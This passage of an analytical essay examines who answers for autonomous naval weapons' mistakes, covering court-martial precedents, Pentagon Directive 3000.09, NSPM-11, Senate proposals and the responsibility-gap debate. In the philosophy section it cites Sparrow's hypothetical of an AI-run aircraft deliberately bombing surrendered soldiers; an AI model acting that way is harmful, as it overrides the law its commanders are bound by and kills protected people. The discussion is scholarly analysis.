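- In 1984 a court-martial convicted Commander Willard Chrisman of negligently operating the USS *Thomaston*, which had run aground off Hawaii.
- In 1989 another convicted Captain Alexander Balian of dereliction for doing too little to help a boat of Vietnamese refugees. He gave them food and water and sailed on, and at least 31 of them reportedly died.
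- In 1990 a third acquitted Commander John Cochrane after the USS *Kinkaid* hit a merchant ship. Cochrane had been asleep in his cabin, and the officers on watch had not told him of the danger.

Courts-martial convicted the two captains who made the fatal or damaging decisions themselves and acquitted the two, Shafer and Cochrane, whose subordinates' errors led to the collisions. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but if the pattern holds, a prosecutor would have a stronger case against the captain of the 12 vessels for the decision to launch them than for the shot at the fishing boat.

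### The Fitzgerald

In the early hours of 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing busy shipping lanes near Japan. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, and his second in command had gone to bed, leaving the officer of the deck and a junior officer in charge on the bridge. Three merchant ships were approaching, and under the international collision rules the *Fitzgerald* had to keep clear of all of them. The two officers discussed what to do and decided not to turn for one of the three, the container ship *ACX Crystal*, partly because they had misidentified it. They realised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors.

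The Navy's investigators, whom Pyle quotes, found that the officer of the deck had failed to manoeuvre, to sound the danger signal or to try to radio the other ship. The officer had also failed to call the captain, although Navy procedures and Benson's own orders required it, so Benson never had the chance to correct the mistake.

The Navy relieved Benson of command, along with commanders at three levels above him. In January 2018 it announced possible criminal charges against Benson, four others, and the captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, another destroyer that had suffered a fatal collision the previous summer. The charges included dereliction of duty, hazarding a vessel and negligent homicide. Prosecutors argued in part that Benson had not adequately supervised the watch or approved an adequate list of people to stand it.

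Junge expected both captains to be acquitted if they were tried, with Cochrane's case the closest precedent. But the *McCain*'s captain pleaded guilty to dereliction in May 2018, as did the *Fitzgerald*'s officer of the deck. Benson fought the charges, and his lawyers argued that senior admirals had prejudiced the case by publicly blaming him. In April 2019 the Navy dropped the charges, for reasons Pyle describes as unrelated to their substance, and the Navy's civilian head publicly censured him instead. No court decided whether Benson was criminally responsible for what his watch officer did while he slept.

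The admirals partly caused their own difficulty. Under command accountability, leaders are expected to say promptly and publicly when a captain has failed, but a fair trial requires them to keep quiet until it is over.

Officers disagreed about whether the Navy had been right to prosecute. Junge welcomed a public hearing but thought the harm from the homicide charge outweighed any good the hearing could do. He feared that other captains would become more cautious and doubted that they would get support if they resisted demands that left too little time for maintenance. In a later essay that Pyle quotes, he argued that accountability should extend to decisions made ashore. Pyle notes that the crew and the staffs above them were carrying out orders, often over the protests of the leaders who later took the blame.

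The older defence of the tradition is that crews need it. In 1952, after another collision had sunk the destroyer USS *Hobson*, the journalist Vermont Royster wrote that it was cruel to hold well-intentioned men to account in this way, but he thought sailors would stop trusting leaders who felt themselves "beyond accountability". This defence is weaker when the ships have no crews. The people who have to trust the captain of the 12 vessels are mostly fishermen, who never agreed to serve under the captain.

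### Pyle's captain on trial in 2026

Pyle's paper opens with an imagined trial in 2026 of a ship's captain for a decision that everybody agrees she did not make. An autonomous system misidentified an approaching ship, misread what that ship was doing and decided not to wake the captain. Several sailors died in the resulting collision. Pyle also retells the *Fitzgerald* collision with automated steering in place of the officer of the deck.

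Pyle argues that the Navy should hold the captain responsible in both versions. People get tired, distracted and moody, and they sometimes ignore orders. A machine responds as programmed, and even a learning machine stays within limits that people have set for it. If the Navy holds captains responsible for unpredictable watch officers, she sees no reason to ask less of them when the subordinate is more predictable. She adds that captains who expect to answer for a machine will be slower to use it where its behaviour is uncertain.

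Pyle describes three criminal routes. The first is the direct charge already discussed, for using a machine as a tool to break the law of war. The second is dereliction, and her example closely resembles the patrol, with a captain launching an autonomous system among fishing vessels without understanding how it will probably behave. The third is negligent homicide. American military law is harsher than the Rome Statute on this point, since a military appeals court held in *United States v. Kick* (1979) that simple negligence is enough. A captain whom the International Criminal Court could not convict might therefore face a court-martial at home.

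But Pyle concedes that such prosecutions seldom succeed, and that proving a machine made a mistake will almost certainly not be enough to convict. She relies mainly on administrative measures, such as relief from command, which can apply to a captain whom it would be unjust to convict.

Some of Pyle's legal citations do not support her conclusions. The requirement that fighters serve under "a person responsible for his subordinates" comes from the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, on prisoners of war, and applies there to militias and similar groups, but Pyle attributes it to the Fourth and extends it to all lawful combatants. She cites Lieutenant William Calley's appeal for the rule that a commander must actually know of the crimes, but Calley took part in the My Lai killings himself. The rule came from the trial of Captain Medina, whose acquittal set no appellate precedent. She also treats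 the disputed strict-liability reading of General Yamashita's trial as settled, and reads a "should have known" test into the Supreme Court's judgment in his case, which left the question of guilt to the military commission.

These errors weaken her history of criminal liability more than her main argument, because an admiral can relieve a captain without relying on any of these precedents.

### A watch officer and an inherited machine

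Pyle's comparison is weakest on what a captain can do about a subordinate before anything goes wrong. On a destroyer, the captain watches young officers handle the ship, decides when each is fit to take charge of the bridge, pairs a weak one with a strong one and removes anybody who ignores standing orders. Pyle reports that one factor in the decision to charge Benson was his failure to create a culture on board that could have prevented the collision. The captain of the 12 vessels cannot create a culture in software that arrived finished from a contractor. Pyle acknowledges that a captain may have almost no control over a machine's training, but argues that the machine's predictability makes up for it.

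That answer depends on the kind of machine. Pyle distinguishes the Phalanx gun, which fires when a target meets a fixed list of criteria, from the systems that concern her, whose responses depend on their own analysis of data and "are not predetermined". She also accepts that learning may lead to outcomes nobody could reasonably foresee. So her claim of predictability fits the Phalanx well, but her argument is about the other kind of machine.

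A system can also be predictable on average but unpredictable in a particular case. The captain can know before launch to expect about two wrong shots, but nobody can predict which two boats the vessels will hit, or on which nights. A captain who knows that a lieutenant is bad in fog can stay on the bridge when the fog comes down. By contrast, the captain of the 12 vessels can use the software's average to decide whether to launch, but not to decide whether to step in on day 20.

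Predictability can also count in the captain's favour. Pyle thinks a commander should not be liable for predictable mistakes that fall within the risks society has accepted. If senior officials approved the software knowing its error rate, two wrong shots would be a result they had accepted, and by her reasoning the captain should not be liable. She also suggests that a commander may be less responsible, or share responsibility, when a superior orders the use of a machine against the commander's advice. These limits make her position much milder than "absolute" responsibility, but an admiral who has lost confidence in the captain is not obliged to apply them.

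How much the Navy can learn about a captain from an accident depends on what the captain controlled. Suppose half of all captains choose the quieter waters of the earlier example, where the chance of at least one wrong shot is 18%, and half choose the busy waters, where it is 86%. If the Navy relieves every captain whose vessels hit a fishing boat, about five in six of those it relieves will have chosen the busy waters, so relief is a crude but fairly informative test of judgement. If the admiral chooses the waters, every captain faces the same odds, and the Navy learns nothing about who should command by relieving the unlucky ones.

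A better argument for Pyle's conclusion treats the software as equipment instead of as a junior officer. Captains have long answered for engines and radars they did not design. Navy regulations require them to carry out the prescribed inspections and tests of their equipment, plus any others they think necessary, and to report to their superiors anything that appreciably reduces the command's effectiveness. A captain who inherits the vessels' software could ask how it performed on local fishing boats, run a trial in home waters and put any doubts in writing. The Navy could fairly hold the captain to that standard, but it would then be judging whether the captain was careful, which is a narrower question than whether something went wrong.

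### Who is captain when nobody is aboard?

All of these sanctions require the Navy to know who the captain is. Under the law of the sea, a warship must be under the command of a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. Only warships may carry out attacks, blockades and other acts of war at sea. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, the commander and crew may work remotely, so a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, caution that international law has not clearly established that a remote operator counts as a ship's master.

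*The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) describes a case in which the answer was unclear. In 2023 the Navy sent four prototype unmanned vessels across the Pacific. According to news reports, two of them, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, carried civilian master mariners with orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. The vessels reportedly also had a large red button that stopped the ship and gave manual control to whoever was on board.

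If the civilian with the button is the captain, the vessel is legally an auxiliary, like a supply ship, and may not attack anyone. If the officer ashore is the captain, someone else can take control of the ship from that officer at any moment. Cheema and Sarandinaki, both Navy lawyers, think the law mainly requires that someone be responsible, so the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. In their view, the remote commander answers for what the ship does, however weak her control over it.

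This settles who is captain, but it separates the title from the ability to command. A working group at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, was less willing to separate the two. Under its 2023 principles for autonomous ships, one human master may be responsible for several ships without being aboard any of them, but should always have the means to intervene. The silent patrol meets that principle only formally, because the captain could send a recall signal but would have no reason to.

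Calling the vessels weapons would avoid the question of who is master. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) write that the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for its use, whereas a vessel must itself be able to meet the duties of a ship. They suggest that remotely piloted craft may count as extensions of the ship that controls them, but craft capable of long autonomous operations are better understood as vessels. Treating the 12 vessels as weapons would also make them resemble drifting mines, which the law prohibits unless they disarm themselves within an hour.

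If they are vessels, the captain takes on duties that a machine may be unable to perform. Fletcher and colleagues report that, in the United States' view, an unmanned ship still has a duty to help people in distress. If the fishing boat's crew survived and were in the water, the vessel could not lift them out, and it would have to break radio silence to call for help. Balian lost his case because he gave refugees too little assistance. The captain of the 12 vessels might never learn that anyone needed help, and so give none.

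The US Navy appoints a commander for a group of unmanned vessels. The first commanding officer of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12, a lieutenant commander, led a team operating several vessels, including *Ranger* (Davidson, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*, 2026). In 2026, lieutenants took over Divisions 11 and 12 (U.S. Navy, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony*, 2026; U.S. Navy, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*, 2026). Both lieutenants answer to a squadron commander. The officer who has to account for the fishing boat could therefore be two or three ranks below a Navy captain and have less power to argue about the software or the silence.

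### Who paid for the accidents so far

The Navy has little experience of applying these rules to unmanned vessels on operations. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported a medium-sized drone boat deploying for the first time in October 2026. But there have been accidents in testing, including the two off California in the summer of 2025, when one drone boat capsized the boat towing it and another hit a stalled rival boat.

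In the first case, the Navy said the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures. Before blaming an officer, anyone would first need to know whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a spokesperson did not answer when asked this.

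After the second accident, the Pentagon's technology unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, according to Reuters. The Navy had dismissed the admiral in charge of buying drone boats, citing "loss of confidence", but the dismissal followed a complaint to its inspector general, not the accidents. Neither DefenseScoop nor Reuters names an officer who lost a post over the accidents.

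The *Truxtun* collision also caused only minor injuries, yet a captain lost his command within two weeks. But the drone boats were small craft on trial, without a commanding officer of their own, and people expect trials to go wrong, so the contrast doesn't show that the Navy is more lenient when a machine is at fault. Pyle's prediction is still untested, because the visible consequences in the drone boat cases fell on a contractor and on the procedures.

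Civilian accidents have ended similarly. In August 2024, an organization testing a 16-foot autonomous boat in Baltimore had switched off the boat's anti-collision system, and a reduced crew was watching from another vessel. The boat hit a rowing scull, and the rower jumped clear just in time. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the US Coast Guard identified five contributing factors.

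Three days later a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over an unmanned research vessel belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The vessel was holding its position automatically while a pilot monitored it from shore. It sat about a foot above the water and could not assess traffic, steer clear or sound a warning. In October 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's monitoring had been too passive for the conditions, which left the vessel without a proper lookout. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the board recommended national standards from the Coast Guard, a more visible design from the manufacturer, and remote monitoring at NOAA that matches how much each vessel can do for itself.

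## What do current rules require of the commander?

Command responsibility and the Navy's rules for commanding officers are both older than autonomous weapons. The main American rule written for such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which defines them. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days. As of early December, three months after the deadline, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though it may no longer be in force.

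### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define an appropriate level. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. There is a good case for this, since a rule strict enough for a month-long patrol among fishing boats would make the Phalanx gun useless against a missile that is seconds away. But a captain can't look up the level required for a particular patrol, and may find out only from an investigator that the level of judgment was too low.

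The directive is more precise about the equipment. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request operator input. Operators must have clear feedback on the system's status and a clear way to switch its functions off. The department's general AI principles also apply, and one calls for the ability to deactivate "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The captain can send the silent patrol a recall signal but receives no feedback, so the patrol meets the requirement for an off switch much better than the requirement for status information, which the captain needs to decide when to use the switch.

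### Why no human has to be in the loop

Military writers call a human "in the loop" if the machine needs approval for each attack, and "on the loop" if the machine attacks by itself while the human watches and can intervene. The 2023 directive requires neither arrangement for autonomous weapons in general. It defines them as weapons that can fire without further human input and sets out a process for approving them, which would be pointless if a human had to approve every shot. A commander can instead exercise judgment earlier, by choosing the weapon, the area, the dates and the kinds of target.

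In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, but the official may have meant the usual practice. Just Security knows of no reports that American forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still make the final decision to attack. A navy could change that practice without a change to the 2023 directive, although a weapon approved only for use with an operator's consent would need a new approval first.

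The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear in places, which affects who is responsible for a strike. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one and break the law of war in doing so, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible. The same problem could arise at sea if a flotilla of missile boats dispersed among fishing boats, because the machine would decide which boats belonged to the flotilla the commander had chosen.

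### The duty of appropriate care

The most direct duty on commanders requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, any relevant treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. This covers both the captain of the 12 vessels and the admiral who ordered the patrol. The engineers' duties come instead from the sections on design and testing.

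| Who | Duty under the 2023 directive | Probable meaning for the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon officials | Approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | Accept or reject its error rate |
| The secretary of the Navy | Design and test it, and make sure commanders understand its limits | Test it on local fishing boats |
| The combatant commander, who leads all US forces in a region | Use it only in ways consistent with its testing and approval | Keep it out of waters unlike those in the tests |
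| The captain and the admiral | Use appropriate care and obey the law and the rules of engagement | Check the tests, settings and area before launch |

The department also leaves "appropriate care" undefined, but the other duties suggest part of what it means. Officials must review a weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Comparing a mission with the approval is therefore one of the few definite checks the directive gives a captain. If officials approved the vessels for open ocean and the admiral sent them into a strait full of fishing boats, the captain could discover the problem by reading the approval, without understanding the software.

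The Navy must also train commanders in what the system can do and where it fails. A captain with that training can more easily object before launch, but will find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

These rules do not require the captain to prevent every mistake. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, but gives no figure for what is acceptable. In the earlier example, the looser firing threshold caused more wrong shots, while the stricter one let more missile boats past. Either could be acceptable under this definition. The captain could use Pyle's argument about accepted risks if senior officials approved the looser threshold knowing its error rate, but the argument is much weaker if the captain chose that threshold.

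The directive sets no penalty for carelessness, but a breach would count as evidence, for example in a trial for dereliction or in an admiral's decision to relieve the captain.

### Senior review and its exceptions

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly after a fault. Before fielding, they also check that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings.

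The main weapons exempt from senior review are semi-autonomous weapons and supervised ones that defend bases, crewed ships or unmanned vessels against other machines. Vessels that fired only at attacking drones, with an operator watching, could therefore be exempt. The 12 vessels need review because they search for targets with nobody watching.

A review would give the captain some protection by showing who had accepted which risk, but there may not have been one. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this power. The secretary must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons, under a legislative provision reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. In 2019, seven years after the first directive,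 a spokesperson also told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a review.

A captain also cannot assume that every program follows the Pentagon's AI guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted these projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

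### The order to update the directive

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an explainer on a software company's blog dated 8 September, still treated the 2023 text as the current rule and the update as ordered but not finished. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

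Under the order, the new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which favours faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could radically change the American approach. The department must also review the directive every year, whereas the 2023 version could stand for ten years. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. An annual review could bring commanders clearer rules, but the standard could also change between a vessel's patrol and an investigation of it.

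### Which obligations NSPM-11 makes commanders answer for

One sentence of the memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met at every level", but it probably does not settle who is accountable for autonomous weapons. "These obligations" refers to the two preceding sentences, which forbid the government to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and require it to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The rest of the accountability sentence also concerns privacy and civil liberties. The provision would clearly cover a commander who used AI to spy on Americans, but probably not a captain whose vessel hit a foreign fishing boat.

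The memorandum's requirement that the government ensure its AI is "controllable" matters more for the patrol. The White House defines this as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. A captain who hears nothing for 30 days cannot monitor the vessels. However, the memorandum requires only that the technology be *designed* to be controllable. A vessel with a good radio would arguably comply even if the admiral removed that control by ordering the radio off.

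The White House memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. Under that definition, a vessel can't be part of the chain, and the captain remains its lowest member. The memorandum wouldn't help the fishing crew's families in court, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government or its officers.

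### Gallego's objections

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that 90 days was too short to analyse how weaker safeguards could endanger American troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that the host country would restrict American forces or expel them from its bases. In the strait, an enemy might disguise fishing boats as missile boats, and the captain would then have to answer for an incident that the enemy had engineered.

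Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and who was working on reducing harm to civilians. None of the questions was about which officer would be accountable for an accident. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had received no reply.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that Congress had an opportunity to put human decisions about force into law.

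### What the Senate would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main provisions. They keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but give it more content by requiring that:

- human operators can supervise the system, and receive enough data to do so
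- they can intervene, end an attack or take manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The committee would also turn the existing senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The most important change for a commander in the Senate draft may be the word "employed". The 2023 directive's requirement for human judgment concerns how a weapon is designed. Under the Senate draft, the department would have to ensure that systems are "designed *and employed*" in a way that lets commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". An admiral who forbids a vessel with a working override to communicate has changed how the navy employs it. The silent patrol might therefore break the Senate's rule while complying with the directive, although "ultimate human responsibility"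 is hardly more precise than the directive's "appropriate levels".

The records would help divide the blame after an accident. If they showed that the vessel had followed the captain's settings, investigators would look at the captain's choices. If the software had misread a clear image, they would look at the testing. A repository would also warn other captains of a fault before they sailed, which would make it harder for them to say they could not have known.

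None of this is binding yet. Congress was still debating the annual bill in early December, and Liang considered the Senate provisions' future uncertain. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate provisions also rely on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Weapons rules cover only part of how a military chooses targets. On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that Bloomberg had seen internal documents and that the doctrine would let AI play a larger part in designating targets. Wondrasek quotes a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and takes it to mean that commanders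 will supervise strikes instead of starting them.

That interpretation goes further than the quotation, because an "action" could be a strike or sending a drone to take a closer look. The Pentagon has not released the new text, so outsiders cannot check which meaning is correct. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also contains a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" but no ethical guidelines.

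Even on the broader reading, the doctrine would not conflict with the directive, which already allows supervised weapons to choose their own targets after the necessary approval. But the commander would answer for failing to stop a machine rather than for deciding to strike, and would therefore need enough time and information to intervene. A doctrine that calls for human monitoring is also little help to a captain on a patrol where monitoring is impossible.

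### Who would answer for Autonomous Warfare Command?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for unmanned and robotic forces under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Two months later, the project's leaders told senior officials that the command's mission had been approved. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), they planned to nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have it partly working by 1 October. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not act.

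Suppose the new Autonomous Warfare Command builds the 12 vessels and trains their software on the wrong fishing boats. It then hands the vessels to the regional command, where the admiral orders the silent patrol. After the wrong shot, command accountability runs from the captain to the admiral to the regional commander. The head of Autonomous Warfare Command is not in that line, although the fault began in that command. Because both four-star commanders would normally answer to the secretary of defense, nobody below the secretary could weigh their mistakes against each other.

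The 2023 directive does not fill this gap. It makes the heads of the military departments, the directors of defence agencies and the commander of Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing weapons, and the combatant commanders responsible for using them properly. A new command that did both would need both sets of duties. If the updated directive does not list it among those who design and test weapons, its duties towards the officers who receive its weapons may depend on whatever Hegseth delegates. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a separate portfolio manager for unmanned systems, whose office would have to fit into this division of duties.

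The Senate committee's draft also includes a robotics command, Autonomous Warfare Command, which would train forces and write doctrine but operate "through other combatant commands". The people who build the systems would therefore remain separate from those who use them. If the command ran patrols itself, one senior officer would control both the software and its use, and could fairly answer for both. The captain at the bottom of the chain of command would still have the same settings and the same lack of communication.

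### Australia and its allies

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, carries a practitioner's article on Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026. The policy requires AI to be lawful, follow the department's principles and have controls proportionate to its risks. But it leaves Australian officers with a similar problem, because it does not specify what a commander must do before approving a target that a machine has recommended.

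The article illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical case. At 2:47 a.m., a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's software, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. The commander has never met the analysts behind it, and spends 30 of those seconds asking a legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. The strike turns out well, but only because the commander happened to improvise a sound procedure. The article suggests several checks that units could try, though none is official policy.

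The allied standards quoted in the article would not have helped much. The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO requires appropriate "judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". NATO comes closest to assigning responsibility but does not specify who holds it. According to the article, Australian commanders in practice work to whichever standard their partner has built into the tool. Australian law still applies to them, including the duties under Additional Protocol I to prevent and report breaches.

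The American directive is stricter about software updates. It requires new tests when a weapon's software changes and a new senior review when the change is substantial. Australia must review new weapons for legality, and the article proposes also requiring a new review when somebody updates or replaces the AI model that recommends targets. The American rule covers weapons but not every program that feeds targets to them.

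### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security reported that, as of July, the talks had not produced one, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. By that point, the talks had created no new legal duty for a commander. The report predates the convention's review conference later in the year.

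In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control". Australia did not join them, and has co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain that take a more permissive position. The effect of requiring meaningful human control would depend on the wording. If the standard required a human to limit a weapon's use, the captain could comply by choosing a small area and a short patrol. If it required a human to be able to understand and veto each use of force, as Wondrasek describes it, no limit on area or time would be enough, and the captain would have to restore communications before every shot or keep the vessels in port.

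## Is it fair to blame a commander for what could not be controlled?

A driver is not to blame for a crash caused by a wheel coming off her car, provided that she had the car checked and drove sensibly. Kneer and Christen (2024) use this example in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* to explain the *control principle*, the idea that people are blameworthy only for what they could sufficiently control. Some philosophers trace the principle to Kant, and it is one reason why criminal law discourages punishment without fault. The principle usually includes foresight. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, decide freely and have alternatives to choose from.

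When one of the 12 vessels fired on the fishing boat, the captain did not know about it and could not stop it. Whether blame is still fair depends on what the captain had decided earlier, which differs between two versions of the patrol. In the *chosen patrol*, the captain asked for the vessels, picked the strait and the firing threshold, and decided on radio silence. In the *imposed patrol*, the captain advised against all of this in writing, but the admiral ordered it anyway.

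### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do and so give the operator control of them. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole, society accepts the loss without blaming anyone.

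Matthias sees a new problem in a rover that learns from the ground it crosses and then drives into a hole by its own decision. The operator never commanded it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, moves the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to try instead. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

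1. People are blameworthy for a harm only if they could control and foresee it well enough.
2. Some autonomous weapons will cause harm that neither their programmers nor their commanders could control or foresee well enough.
3. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore nobody is blameworthy for some of the harm. This is the responsibility gap.
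5. Fighting justly requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
6. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 5 as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody accepts responsibility for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

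The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges premise 3. That dispute matters little to the captain, because a navy that could punish a vessel would still have to decide what to do about its commander.

Matthias's argument concerns machines that keep learning while they work, so it may not fit the 12 vessels. If their software stays as it was when engineers tested it, the test record can partly serve as an operating manual. If the vessels adjust what they recognise during the patrol, the record may be out of date by the third week. Sparrow's argument may not fit them either. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) argues that it covers only machines that choose their own ends but cannot feel, which excluded every military robot then in existence. A vessel that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat is pursuing the captain's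 ends badly rather than choosing its own.

### Blame traced back to the launch

An obvious reply to premise 2 is that the commander controlled the decision to launch. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this answer, and he accepts it for weapons that are merely unreliable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may land off target and remains responsible if they do. If a weapon's makers disclosed a fault, whoever uses it anyway takes on the responsibility. But Sparrow thinks the reply fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer did not control that choice. He also finds it odd to advertise a weapon as "smart" and then treat its mistakes like stray shells.

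For the fishing boat, the artillery comparison works better than Sparrow's argument suggests. The captain of the chosen patrol could not have stopped that particular shot that night, but could have prevented nine in ten such shots by picking the quieter waters of the earlier example. Matthias dismisses this sort of knowledge, remarking that a statistic about how well most elevators run does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. That seems wrong for a decision to launch, which has to rest on averages.

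Tracing blame to the decision to launch also limits that blame. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* argues that airline pilots whose autopilot causes a crash are responsible at most for a poor decision to rely on it, such as using it in conditions where they knew it made mistakes. Similarly, a captain who read the tests, chose the quieter waters and set a sensible threshold would deserve no blame if a vessel still hit a fishing boat.

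Luck also makes it harder to assign blame fairly. If 100 captains each sent such a patrol into the quieter waters, about 18 would have at least one wrong shot. All 100 made the same decision, so a navy that relieves only those 18 of command is judging them by results. If the decision is what deserves blame, either all 100 captains deserve it or none do.

The reply is weakest when nobody could foresee even the type of accident, as when two vessels react to each other in a new way and sink a ferry. The captain could have predicted that something might go wrong, but that is true of every operation, and if it were enough for blame, premise 1 would protect nobody. Such cases may leave a gap in responsibility, but the gap would support Sparrow's conclusion only if such accidents were typical of the weapon.

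By the same reasoning, blame for the imposed patrol falls on the admiral, who made the choices and had the captain's warning in writing. The warning proves that the captain foresaw the harm, perhaps more clearly than a captain who never asked about the software would have. But foreseeing harm without being able to control it is not enough to make the captain blameworthy, unless the captain should have refused the order.

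### Unpredictable people and unpredictable machines

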